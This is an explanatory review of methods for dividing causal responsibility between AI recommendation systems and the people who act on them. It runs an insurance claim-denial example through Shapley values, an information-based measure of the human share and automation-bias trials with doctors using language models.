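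Ordinary business records are less reliable than a trial because, in daily use, the system chooses which claims to recommend for denial, and it probably chooses ones that reviewers would tend to deny anyway. Suppose that, with the bonus in force, it recommends denial for half of all claims, and reviewers deny 90% of these and 50% of the rest. The formula then gives a PN of 44%. In the trial, however, reviewers with a bonus and no recommendation denied 60% of claims overall. If they deny 50% of the claims that the system doesn't select, they must deny 70% of those it does select, even without a recommendation. So of every 90 denials that follow a recommendation, 20 would not have happened without it, which gives a corrected PN of 22%. Tian and Pearl give a general correction that combines trial results with records.

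### How many denials are overdetermined

Either pressure alone would have been enough for between 40 and 50 of every 80 denials, according to the earlier calculation from the trial's four rates, which also assumed no prevention. The table shows how the denials divide at each end of that range.

| What it took for the reviewer to deny the claim | Fewest overdetermined | Most overdetermined |
|---|---|---|
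| Neither pressure | 10 | 10 |
| The recommendation; the bonus was not enough | 20 | 10 |
| The bonus; the recommendation was not enough | 10 | 0 |
| Either pressure | 40 | 50 |
| Both pressures together | 0 | 10 |
| All denials under both pressures | 80 | 80 |

Both columns produce the same four rates in the trial. With the recommendation alone, for example, reviewers deny 70 claims in each column (10 + 20 + 40 in the left and 10 + 10 + 50 in the right). A trial of a million claims would measure the four rates more precisely but still could not distinguish between the columns.

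More detailed data could narrow the range for the overdetermined share. Suppose half the claims are large and half small. With the recommendation alone, reviewers deny 80% of the large claims and 60% of the small ones. With the bonus alone, they deny 50% of the large claims and 70% of the small ones. For both sizes, they deny 10% with neither pressure and 80% with both. The averages match the original trial, but the same calculation now gives an overdetermined share of exactly 40 per 100 large claims and 40 to 50 per 100 small ones, or 40 to 45 overall. Ordinary records can also narrow the limits on PN and related quantities when combined with a trial. A later paper with the same main title, *Probabilities of Causation* (2022), studies how much these records help, and *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) still starts from Tian and Pearl's limits.

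The no-prevention assumption matters more here than it does for PN. Without it, the four rates allow any number of overdetermined denials from 0 to 60. The number could be 0 only if, in 20 of every 100 claims, the reviewer would deny the claim under either pressure alone but become suspicious and pay it when the software and the pay scheme both favoured denial. That seems unlikely for so many claims, but the rates do not rule it out.

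### The Shapley value

Unlike these figures, the Shapley value divides the 70 extra denials between the recommendation and the bonus. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for games in which players cooperate. Each contributor's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the contributors could join.

Two pressures can be added in two orders. If the recommendation comes first, it raises the denial rate by 60 points, from 10% to 70%, and the bonus then adds 10. If the bonus comes first, it adds 50 points and the recommendation then adds 20. The recommendation's share is the average of 60 and 20, which is 40 points. The bonus's share is the average of 10 and 50, which is 30.

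For n contributors, the share of contributor i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, |S| is the number of contributors in S, and v(S) is the denial rate when only that group is present. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the contributors in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The main argument for the rule is that no other rule meets three reasonable conditions. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, restate a known proof of this for several agents acting together, where an agent can be a person or a program. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole effect, here 70 points. Symmetry requires equal shares for contributors that make the same difference to every group. Contribution monotonicity requires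 a contributor's share to depend only on the differences that contributor makes, and never to fall when those differences grow. Together, the conditions imply that a contributor who never makes a difference receives nothing.

Shapley values are also additive, so an insurer could calculate them separately for each type of claim, or for each denial, and add the results. If only the recommendation was enough to cause a denial, the whole denial counts toward the recommendation. If either pressure was enough, or if the denial took both, each gets half. The recommendation's share is 20 plus half of 40 in the left column of the table, and 10 plus half of 50 plus half of 10 in the right column. Both come to 40, so the insurer can calculate the shares without knowing which column is true. However, the rule treats "either was enough" and "it took both" alike, whereas Chockler and Halpern's degree of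 responsibility distinguishes them.

### Objections to the even split

The trial measured the 70 points but not the 40–30 division, which comes from the convention of splitting the overlap equally. If the insurer had installed the AI system before it introduced the bonus, the manager could say that the bonus raised denials from 70% to 80% and accept responsibility for 10 points, not 30. If the bonus had come first, the vendor could make the same argument and accept 20 points, not 40.

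The reviewer's thought process could also justify an unequal split. Suppose the left column is correct and, in the 40 denials where either pressure alone would have been enough, the reviewer accepted the recommendation before thinking about the bonus. The recommendation then pre-empted the bonus in those 40 cases, so it caused 60 denials in total and the bonus caused 10.

The shares also depend on how the analyst lists the contributors. Suppose the bonus and one other pressure would each have produced a denial alone, so each gets half. An analyst who treated the bonus as two payments, each large enough by itself, would count three pressures and give each a third, which would raise the pay scheme's share from a half to two thirds.

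An equal split is still a sensible default when nobody has evidence about the order or the path. But anyone who reports the 40 and the 30 should also report the ranges behind them, which are 20 to 60 for the recommendation and 10 to 50 for the bonus.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic raise a different objection, that the Shapley value can discourage good conduct. In their simulation, one agent steered a figure across a grid with hazards, and an overseer could override its moves but incurred a penalty for doing so. The overseer used a model of the agent's behaviour to decide when to intervene, and the researchers varied the model's accuracy. Under the Shapley value, the overseer could receive less blame when its model was wrong than when it was correct. A reviewer who decides when to override an AI system has a similar job, and could in principle receive more blame for doing it better.

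They prove that no rule can avoid this while also being efficient and symmetric and assigning no blame to agents that make no difference. The alternatives they discuss give up efficiency. Marginal contribution assigns each agent blame only for the improvement it could have made alone. Their own rule, average participation, takes every possible group of agents, calculates how much it could have improved the outcome, divides that amount equally among the members that make a difference, and averages over the groups. For the recommendation, this gives (20 + 70/2)/3, or 18.3 points.

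| Rule | Recommendation | Bonus | Total assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Average participation | 18.3 | 15 | 33.3 |
| Shapley value | 40 | 30 | 70 |

The objection matters only for the people who create each pressure, because a bonus cannot respond to incentives. The drawback of the alternatives is that they assign more than half of the effect to nobody, which would benefit the vendor and the manager.

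The same paper considers how to assign blame when an investigator is unsure how the agents behave. It proposes "Blackstone consistency", the principle that uncertainty should never increase anyone's blame, named after the jurist's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Each agent therefore receives the lowest share compatible with the evidence. If each of the insurer's four rates could be wrong by 3 points in either direction, the recommendation's Shapley value could be as low as 34 and the bonus's as low as 24. The investigator would assign 58 points and leave 12 of the measured 70 unassigned.

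### When one decision changes the next

A claim may go through an initial review, a request for records and an appeal, and each step affects what the next person sees. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study causation in such sequences in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. The process in the title models several agents acting over time, each seeing only part of the situation, with chance affecting what happens next.

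In one of their examples, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and uses the second only if the water is not already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first opportunity and the victim dies. Changing the first action alone would not have saved the victim, so under the but-for test the cause is the strange pair of poisoning the water the first time and not poisoning it the second time. An insurer would be in the assassin's position if it had an automatic check that refused whatever the first reviewer approved.

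The Halpern–Pearl definition works well for that example but less well for another. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. The assassin watches, then poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. The definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause because it lets an analyst hold the poison in the wine fixed, and an antidote in the wine would then have saved the victim. Yet the victim would have died whichever drink the bodyguard chose. The same would be true of an auditor who could inspect only one of two queues, if a manager saw which one the auditor chose and sent the doubtful denials through the other.

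The paper's new definition depends on what each agent knew. It starts with a minimal set of actions that would have changed the outcome if they had all been different. An action in that set is part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined alternative. Otherwise it is a background condition. Under this definition, the assassin's first poisoning is the cause of death in the first example, and the bodyguard is not a cause in the second.

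The paper also revises the degree of responsibility so that an agent's own backup plans do not lower it. Under the older measure, an assassin who would have tried again after failing has a degree of 1/2, because two actions must change, while one who would have given up has a degree of 1. Under the revised measure, both get 1. In simulations of a card game, correcting the problems with the older definitions changed the players' degrees of responsibility by as much as 50% to 112% in total, depending on the method of attribution.

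These calculations quickly become too large to do exactly. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) presents a method that searches for the most important causes using a fixed amount of computing. In three card games, it almost always did better than simpler searches. Triantafyllou and Radanovic also found that even unlimited computing may not give a good approximation if too much uncertainty remains about the hidden circumstances behind the decisions, which in the insurer's case include what the reviewer was thinking.

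### Effects that pass through someone else's choices

An AI system's advice can change an outcome directly, or by changing what a person does later. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) separates these two effects, using the example of treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system suggests treatments, and a clinician may override them. Suppose the patient would have done better if the system had suggested a different treatment. That treatment may have been medically better, or it may only have prompted the clinician to step in.

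Their method compares three versions of events:

1. The system makes the alternative suggestion, and the analyst notes how the clinician would have acted from then on.
2. The system makes its actual suggestion, and everything happens as it did.
3. The system makes its actual suggestion, but the clinician acts as in version 1 and the system's later suggestions stay as in version 2.

The difference in outcome between versions 3 and 2 is the clinician-specific effect, the part of the effect that works only through the clinician's behaviour. In the insurer's basic case this is the whole effect, because the recommendation can cause a denial only by influencing the reviewer. The insurer would learn more from the method if the software also acted by itself, for example by choosing which medical records to request.

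Data on what people did cannot determine the size of such an effect, because versions 1 and 3 never happened. The researchers therefore assume "noise monotonicity", a restriction on how hidden chance factors influence each step. In models with yes/no variables, it implies the no-prevention assumption. Any observed behaviour is compatible with noise monotonicity, so observation alone could never disprove it.

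*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for dividing an effect among everyone it passes through. In one simulated case, a clinician followed the system's advice to use mechanical ventilation and the treatment failed. Overriding the advice and giving drugs that raise blood pressure would have had an 82% chance of success. The method attributes 54.4% of the effect of overriding to changes in the patient's condition and 45.6% to what the system and the clinician would have done afterwards. It divides the second share between the system and the clinician using the Shapley value. The researchers suggest that a clinician might be expected to foresee the effects on the patient but not the system's later responses, in which case the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision.

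Measuring each party's effect separately would not have worked, because the separate effects of the system and the clinician differed from their combined effect by up to 95% across 8,728 alternative actions in simulated treatments that failed. The reason is similar to why 20 and 10 do not add up to 70 in the insurer's trial.

The simulations also varied how much the clinician trusted the system. As trust rose, the share of the effect passing through the clinician's later choices fell, reaching zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation. By this measure, a reviewer who approves every recommendation transmits none of the effect of earlier decisions, even though no denial can happen without the reviewer's approval. The measure describes the reviewer's influence fairly, but it is a poor guide to blame because reviewers could reduce their share by no longer paying attention.

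### Errors that the AI flags for a human

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, reject the Shapley value for this purpose. They object that it assigns more blame to whoever contributes more, and that it relies on what actually happens instead of what a responsible AI system ought to know. The first objection is odd if the aim is to measure causal responsibility, since a larger contribution should produce a larger share. The second changes the question from what a system caused to what standard it should meet.

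Their measure of blameworthiness compares a policy a with an alternative a′:

δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(bad outcome under a) − P(bad outcome under a′)}.

They then multiply the result by a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the blame if policy a makes decisions cheaper. If the bad outcome is a denial, then before this reduction, using the AI system scores 0.2 (80% minus 60%) at an insurer that pays the bonus and 0.6 at one that doesn't.

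For individual errors, they consider a system that decides cases by itself when it is confident and flags them for a human when it is not. An error is "avoidable" if a human working alone would not have made it, and "inevitable" if the human would have. The AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism are responsible for avoidable errors and for inevitable errors that the AI did not flag. The human is responsible for inevitable errors that the AI flagged.

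They tested this on a set of 5,863 chest X-rays, looking for pneumonia. No doctors took part. A stronger neural network, ResNet-18, stood in for the doctor, and a weaker one played the AI. Performance, measured by the F1 score, which combines how many of the system's pneumonia diagnoses were right with how many pneumonia cases it found, was 0.896 for the stronger network alone and 0.831 for the two together. The combined system made 158 errors:

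| Type of error | Number | Who is responsible under the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable and flagged | 2 | The human |
| Inevitable and not flagged | 83 | The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism |
| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism |

The experiment counted the errors, but the last column depends on how the researchers define responsibility. This matters most for the 83 unflagged errors. The researchers acknowledge that flagging them would have changed nothing, because the stand-in doctor would have made the same errors. They still hold the AI responsible because they think it should always consider asking for help. That may be a good rule for designers, but it does not describe causal responsibility. The count of 73 also leaves out any X-rays that the weaker network read correctly and the stronger one would have misread.

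Their study of essay marking is weaker. GPT-4 replaced one of two human markers, and the combined marks had an agreement score of 0.478 with the reference marks, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers subtracted this from 1 and reported a blameworthiness of 0.522. But their definition requires a comparison with humans working alone, who do not agree perfectly either. If two human markers had scored 0.7, for example, the difference would have been 0.222.

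The framework would also be harsh on the insurer's reviewer. Suppose all 70 extra denials under both pressures were of valid claims, sending every claim to the reviewer counts as flagging it, and neither pressure ever prevents a denial. Reviewers with only the bonus would still have made 50 of those errors, so these errors are "inevitable" and the reviewer is responsible for them. The AI and its designer are responsible for the other 20. The manager who introduced the bonus is responsible for none, because the bonus is present in both of the cases being compared.

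### Chance, ability and reward

Qi and colleagues leave sequences of decisions to future research. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, which does not cite their work, presents the closest later method and returns to the Shapley value. The method covers repeated actions that agents may choose at random and that can fail.

In an adaptation of the NESS test, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it belongs to a group whose chosen behaviour guarantees that outcome, and the rest of the group could not guarantee it alone. To measure how responsible each agent is, the method calculates the probability of the outcome for every possible group, assuming that everyone outside the group does their best to prevent it, and then uses these probabilities to calculate each agent's Shapley value.

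The paper's example has two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. If they brake, the first car has a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second has a 60% chance. Neither brakes, and they crash. The chance of a crash would have been 0.6 if only the second had braked, 0.2 if only the first had, and 0.12 if both had. The first car's degree of responsibility is the average of 0.6 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.64. The second car's is the average of 0.2 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.6, which is 0.24. Both did the same thing, but the first car is more responsible because its brakes were more likely to work.

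The two degrees add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk that neither car could have removed. In the running case, the equivalent remainder is the 10 claims per 100 that the insurer's reviewers deny under neither pressure. The method also considers ability, which could matter in that case. A reviewer with an hour for each file is better able to prevent a wrongful denial than one with three minutes, and would bear more responsibility for the same decision.

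The paper also models how agents would behave if they cared about responsibility. Each agent maximises its expected reward minus λ times its degree of responsibility, where λ is a weight that the modeller chooses. The method looks for a combination of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. This resembles the position of a reviewer weighing a bonus against the prospect of having to answer for a denial. To use the method, the insurer would need to know how large a bonus it takes to make a reviewer accept a given amount of responsibility, which it could learn only by observing real reviewers.

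## An information measure of the human share and its laboratory test

Counterfactual tests and Shapley values both require an estimate of what would have happened without the AI system. An organisation that never switches its system off may not have one, but it is more likely to have a record of what the system recommended and what its staff decided. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, the engineers Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a measure that needs only this record. Their main example is an autonomous weapon that needs a human operator's involvement before it fires. They rejected Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility because it applies to one known set of past actions, whereas a designer wants to know how much a person will contribute on average.

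### Entropy and the human share

In information theory, entropy is the amount of uncertainty about something before anyone observes it. For a decision X, it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of each possible decision and the unit is the bit. If a reviewer denies half of all claims, the entropy of the decision is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If the reviewer denies 90%, it falls to 0.47 bits, because anyone who guessed "denied" would usually be right. If the reviewer denies every claim, it is 0.

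Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If X is the reviewer's decision and Y is the system's output, then

human share = H(X|Y) / H(X), where H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y),

and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two together. (Two of the researchers' later papers misprint the last term as H(X).) The share is 0 if the recommendation always reveals the decision, and 1 if it gives no clue to it.

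Suppose the system recommends denial for half of all claims and payment for the other half, and the reviewer agrees 90% of the time in both halves. They both choose denial for 45% of claims, both choose payment for 45%, and disagree in each direction for 5%. H(X,Y) is therefore 1.47 bits. Subtracting the 1 bit of H(Y) leaves 0.47, and since H(X) is also 1 bit, the human share is 0.47. The human share would be 0.08 if the reviewer agreed 99% of the time.

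The share measures how unpredictable the decision is, not how good it is. A reviewer who always did the opposite of the system's recommendation would score 0, and one who ignored it and tossed a coin would score 1.

### Predicting the share

To predict the share for a particular system, Douer and Meyer use signal detection theory, which describes how people and instruments distinguish a signal from noise. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average readings for the two kinds of case, in standard deviations. The threshold is how strong the evidence must be before a person or system flags a case. For an inspector who rejects items that seem defective, the best threshold is

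β = [(1 − p)/p] × [(value of accepting a good item − value of rejecting one) / (value of rejecting a defective item − value of accepting one)],

where p is the proportion of defective items. The inspector should reject an item when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a defective item as from a good one.

The predictions assume that the user is rational, knows how accurate the system is, and makes the best use of its output. If the user and the system have the same threshold, the human share rises with the user's sensitivity and falls with the system's. In the researchers' calculations, it drops below 20% when the system's sensitivity is more than double the user's.

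A less obvious prediction is that a rational user will rely less on a system, even one much more accurate than they are, if they and its designer disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. The disagreement makes the system's advice suit the user less well. A bonus for denials could create such a disagreement, because it makes a wrongful denial less bad for the reviewer.

### The first experiment

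In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model on 60 students, who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle on a screen. Defective items, 40% of the total, tended to be taller than intact ones, but the heights overlapped. The system showed a red light if it classified the item as defective and a green light if it classified it as intact. Participants gained 1 point for each correct decision, lost 1 for rejecting an intact item and lost 2 for accepting a defective one. Their best threshold without the system's help was therefore (0.6/0.4) × (2/3) = 1.

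The researchers gave half the participants an easy version of the task, with a sensitivity of 2.3, and the other half a hard version, with a sensitivity of 1. Every participant judged 100 items with each of two systems. One system had a sensitivity of 2.3 and classified 87% of items correctly, and the other had a sensitivity of 1 and classified 69% correctly. The first 50 items with each system were mainly for practice.

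| Participants | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| More accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| More accurate | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

The shares rose and fell as predicted, but the less accurate participants kept far too large a share when they had the more accurate system. Their sensitivity with the system's help was 2.0, below the system's own 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Douer and Meyer conclude that these participants overestimated their own ability, which is the reverse of automation bias.

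### When the system's threshold differs

The second experiment tested the prediction about conflicting incentives. All 30 participants, again students, did the hard version of the task. Both systems had a sensitivity of 2.3, which was always better than the participants' own, and differed only in their threshold. One used the participants' own best threshold of 1. The other used 0.03, so it flagged an item even when the evidence was about 30 times as likely to come from an intact one.

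This second system caught 99.6% of defective items but also flagged 65% of intact ones. Its light was red for about 80% of items, and only 51% of those were defective. A green light was correct 99% of the time. Each participant used both systems, and half the participants started with this one.

| System's threshold | Predicted human share | Measured human share | Participants' rating of their own contribution (1–7) |
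|---|---|---|---|
| Matched participants' incentives | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Differed from them | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The human share roughly doubled when the threshold differed, although the system was just as good at telling the items apart. The 43% is also consistent with the 46% from the first experiment, where a different group of students worked under the same conditions. In both cases, participants kept more than three times the share a rational user would have. With the other system, they responded almost ideally to red lights but trusted green ones too little. They should have accepted nearly every item with a green light, but they still rejected those that looked moderately tall.

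Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the predicted and measured shares correlated at 0.98. This is strong evidence that the model ranks situations correctly, but weaker evidence for the percentages themselves, because the measured shares averaged 16 points higher than the predicted ones.

Participants' ratings of their own contribution had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares across the six conditions. Douer and Meyer also report that in the second experiment the ratings and shares were identical after normalisation. That means little if normalising gave both sets the same average and spread, because any two pairs of numbers in the same order would then match. Their statistical analysis suggests that the ratings depended more on how good participants thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. A reviewer who tells an investigator "I just followed the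 software" may likewise be expressing an opinion of the software.

Like the insurer's problem, the experiment involved conflicting incentives. However, the researchers changed the system's threshold, not the participants' rewards, and nobody stood to gain from a wrong answer.

### Agreement without influence

The main objection to the measure is that people can agree with a system without being influenced by it. Suppose the insurer's system records its recommendations but the reviewer never sees them. If the reviewer and the system each judge about 95% of claims correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 90% of claims. With equal numbers of denials and payments, the human share is again 0.47, the same as for a reviewer who read every recommendation and followed nine out of ten. A reviewer who wanted the bonus could also get this score without seeing the recommendations,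 if the system would have denied most of the claims they denied for money.

The formula cannot distinguish these reviewers because it uses only the record of outputs and decisions. One minus the human share is Theil's uncertainty coefficient, a standard measure of statistical association. Douer and Meyer acknowledge the connection but say they apply their measure within a model of how information passes between the system and the user. That model assumes the user sees the output and takes it into account, which is the point in dispute when a reviewer claims to have decided independently.

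The measure is easier to defend as a measure of how much of the decision the insurer could not have predicted from the software alone. That amount is the same for all three reviewers, and knowing it would help an insurer decide whether it needs a reviewer at all. But the measure is a poor way to divide causal responsibility for overdetermined denials, because it assigns the whole overlap to the system, whereas the Shapley value splits it equally.

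The problem also affects the laboratory results. In the first experiment, a more accurate participant who ignored the more accurate system would have had a human share of a little under 80%, not 100%, because both were usually right. The measured share was 60%, so more than half of the 40 points credited to the system could have arisen without any influence from it. A less accurate participant who ignored the same system would have scored about 95%. Less accurate participants actually scored 43% and 46%, so the system must have influenced them.

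Douer and Meyer also had direct evidence that the light influenced participants. They knew the height of every rectangle, and could see that participants rejected shorter rectangles when the light was red than when it was green. An insurer has no comparable measurement of how strong a claim looked to the reviewer.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term "informational overlap" for what a person and an AI system both know. In its model, both form their judgements from a common pool of cues, and the more their information overlaps, the less the AI adds. The overlap could be large at the insurer, where the reviewer and the software may read the same medical record.

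One way to separate influence from agreement is to record people's decisions before they see the AI's advice. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an experiment that did this. People's unaided decisions captured about 15% of the available information value, and their decisions with AI predictions captured 30%, although the predictions alone offered about 65%. Measuring the improvement in people's decisions required the unaided decisions as a baseline.

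### The bonus counts as the reviewer's share

The insurer's trial offers another solution because any difference between the groups with and without a recommendation comes from the recommendation, not from a shared reading of the file. If the groups are the same size and "no recommendation" counts as one of the system's two outputs, the human share is 70% without the bonus and 96% with it.

The bonus therefore adds 26 points to the reviewer's share, even though the manager introduced it. The formula allows for only two contributors, and it credits the human with everything that the system's output does not explain, including the effects of pay, tiredness and chance. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) takes the opposite approach to text written with AI, crediting the person only for what their input explains. It divides the information that the text shares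 with that input by the total information in the text. An insurer could adapt this idea by treating the bonus as a separate input.

A very large bonus for rejections would make the measure undefined. In the factory task, an extra point for every rejection would have lowered the participants' best threshold from 1 to 0.375. With two extra points per rejection, they could have rejected everything and scored no worse. H(X) would then be 0, and the human share would be 0 divided by 0.

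### Limits and later work

Douer and Meyer state several limits. The measure assumes that the probabilities stay the same over time (stationarity). If a reviewer reads files carefully in January but approves recommendations automatically by June, the year's average describes neither period. The researchers suggest recalculating the share at intervals to see whether it settles. Their predictions also assume that users know exactly how accurate the system is. The participants in their experiments were mostly engineering students who learned at once whether each answer was right, whereas a claims reviewer may never find out.

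Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor indicated that a milk tank was empty, the operator started a cleaning process that would ruin any milk still inside. The alerts were correct 99.975% of the time and checking a tank caused a costly delay, so the best policy was always to follow the alert. The model therefore gave the operator a share of zero. The researchers calculated that share from what an ideal operator would do rather than from records of what the operators did.

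They also asked five employees about an imagined case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator assigned the imagined operator little responsibility for the loss, while the shift supervisor assigned them all of it. The researchers call these answers anecdotal. The disagreement is understandable. An operator who always obeys adds nothing to the alerts on average, but the milk would not have been ruined if this operator had not started the cleaning.

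Because the human share is an average, it cannot be applied to one denial. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two measures for single events. The first compares three estimates of the probability that a warning is correct, based on the system's output, the person's own evidence, and both together:

human share = D(both, system) / [D(both, system) + D(both, own)].

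D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical probability distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the paper's example, the estimated probability is 72% based on the system's output alone, 1% based on the person's evidence alone and 8% based on both. The combined estimate is much closer to the person's estimate than to the system's, so the human share is 79%.

The second measure scores how reasonable the person's choice was by comparing its expected payoff with that of the best option. In the example, the person dismisses the warning, and the warning turns out to be correct. The choice still gets the maximum score of 1 because the warning had only an 8% chance of being right.

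Neither measure shows whether the system influenced the person. The first treats the person as having combined the two sources perfectly, even if they never looked at the screen, and it always gives a share of 0.5 when both sources indicate the same probability. The second takes the person's own payoffs as given, so if the insurer's bonus were large enough, refusing an almost certainly valid claim would count as fully reasonable.

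## Experiments on following AI advice, with and without a motive

Douer and Meyer could tell that the light influenced their participants because they controlled what each person saw. Researchers who study automation bias do the same with advice about patients, flights or job performance. In the standard design, people judge the same cases without advice, with correct advice and with wrong advice. The harm from wrong advice is how much worse people judge with it than without any advice. Some researchers leave out the unaided group and compare wrong advice with correct advice, which usually gives a larger gap because it also includes the benefit of correct advice.

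People who rely on automation can make two kinds of error. In a commission error, they follow wrong advice, as when the insurer's reviewer refuses a valid claim because the system recommended refusal. In an omission error, they miss something because the system did not flag it. For example, if the insurer's system highlighted medical records that support a claim, a reviewer might overlook an important record that it had not highlighted. Both definitions assume that the automation caused the error, but only a comparison with an unaided group can show how many people would have made the same mistake anyway.

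Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested people in a flight simulator. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, and half flew with a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students with only their instruments did better than those with the computer.

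In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the system was simulated, so the figures describe responses to supposed AI advice, not to a product in use.

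### Doctors with advice from a language model

More recent experiments use language models, which can explain their advice in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received error-free recommendations, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

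Doctors with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Only half the cases contained errors, so the drop on those cases was probably about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the drop may have been larger among doctors who read the wrong advice.

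The course did not make doctors immune to wrong advice. It may still have helped, but every participant had taken it, so the trial cannot show whether it did. No group worked without ChatGPT either, so part of the gap may exist because correct advice helped the other doctors.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 US radiologists among four groups, one without AI and three with advice from GPT-4 in different formats. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans.

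| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the unaided group | How often radiologists' diagnoses matched a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

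In the last column, the lower figure in each range is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation, and the higher figure is for wrong diagnoses with a wrong explanation. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list discourages doctors from considering anything not on it, whereas step-by-step reasoning gives them something to check.

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, and the formats did not produce the same errors. It also counts any matching diagnosis as following the advice, even one that the radiologist would have reached alone. Douer and Meyer's human share has the same problem. When the researchers kept only the cases that every format got right or every format got wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They reply that this removes the cases where the advice made the most difference. An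 earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased recommendations.

Expertise mattered less here than in the mammography experiment. The pattern was similar for radiologists with more than 12 years in the field and those with fewer. Specialists judging cases from their own specialty gained about 13 points from step-by-step reasoning, but even they did not gain significantly from the list of five.

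Neither trial varied what the doctors stood to gain. Spitzer and colleagues' trial corresponds to both rows of the "no bonus" column in the insurer's table, and the trial in Pakistan corresponds to only the lower row.

### When people rely too little on the advice

In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so on average the radiologists would have done better to accept all its diagnoses, including the wrong ones.

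Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found something similar in an earlier trial with 50 US doctors, published as *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% for doctors who could use a language model and 74% for those who could not, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it.

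The randomised trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also tested for automation bias in real consultations. Some doctors received a chatbot's assessment of the patient beforehand. If they had simply adopted it, their clinical notes should have differed from those of doctors who received no assessment. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and the groups did not differ significantly in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

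The researchers call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's text. It is good evidence that the chatbot did not change the notes much on average. But the notes would also look alike if the doctors had adopted text that usually matched what they would have written anyway. The researchers did not insert wrong assessments, so the trial does not show how the doctors would have responded to one.

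### Selective adherence

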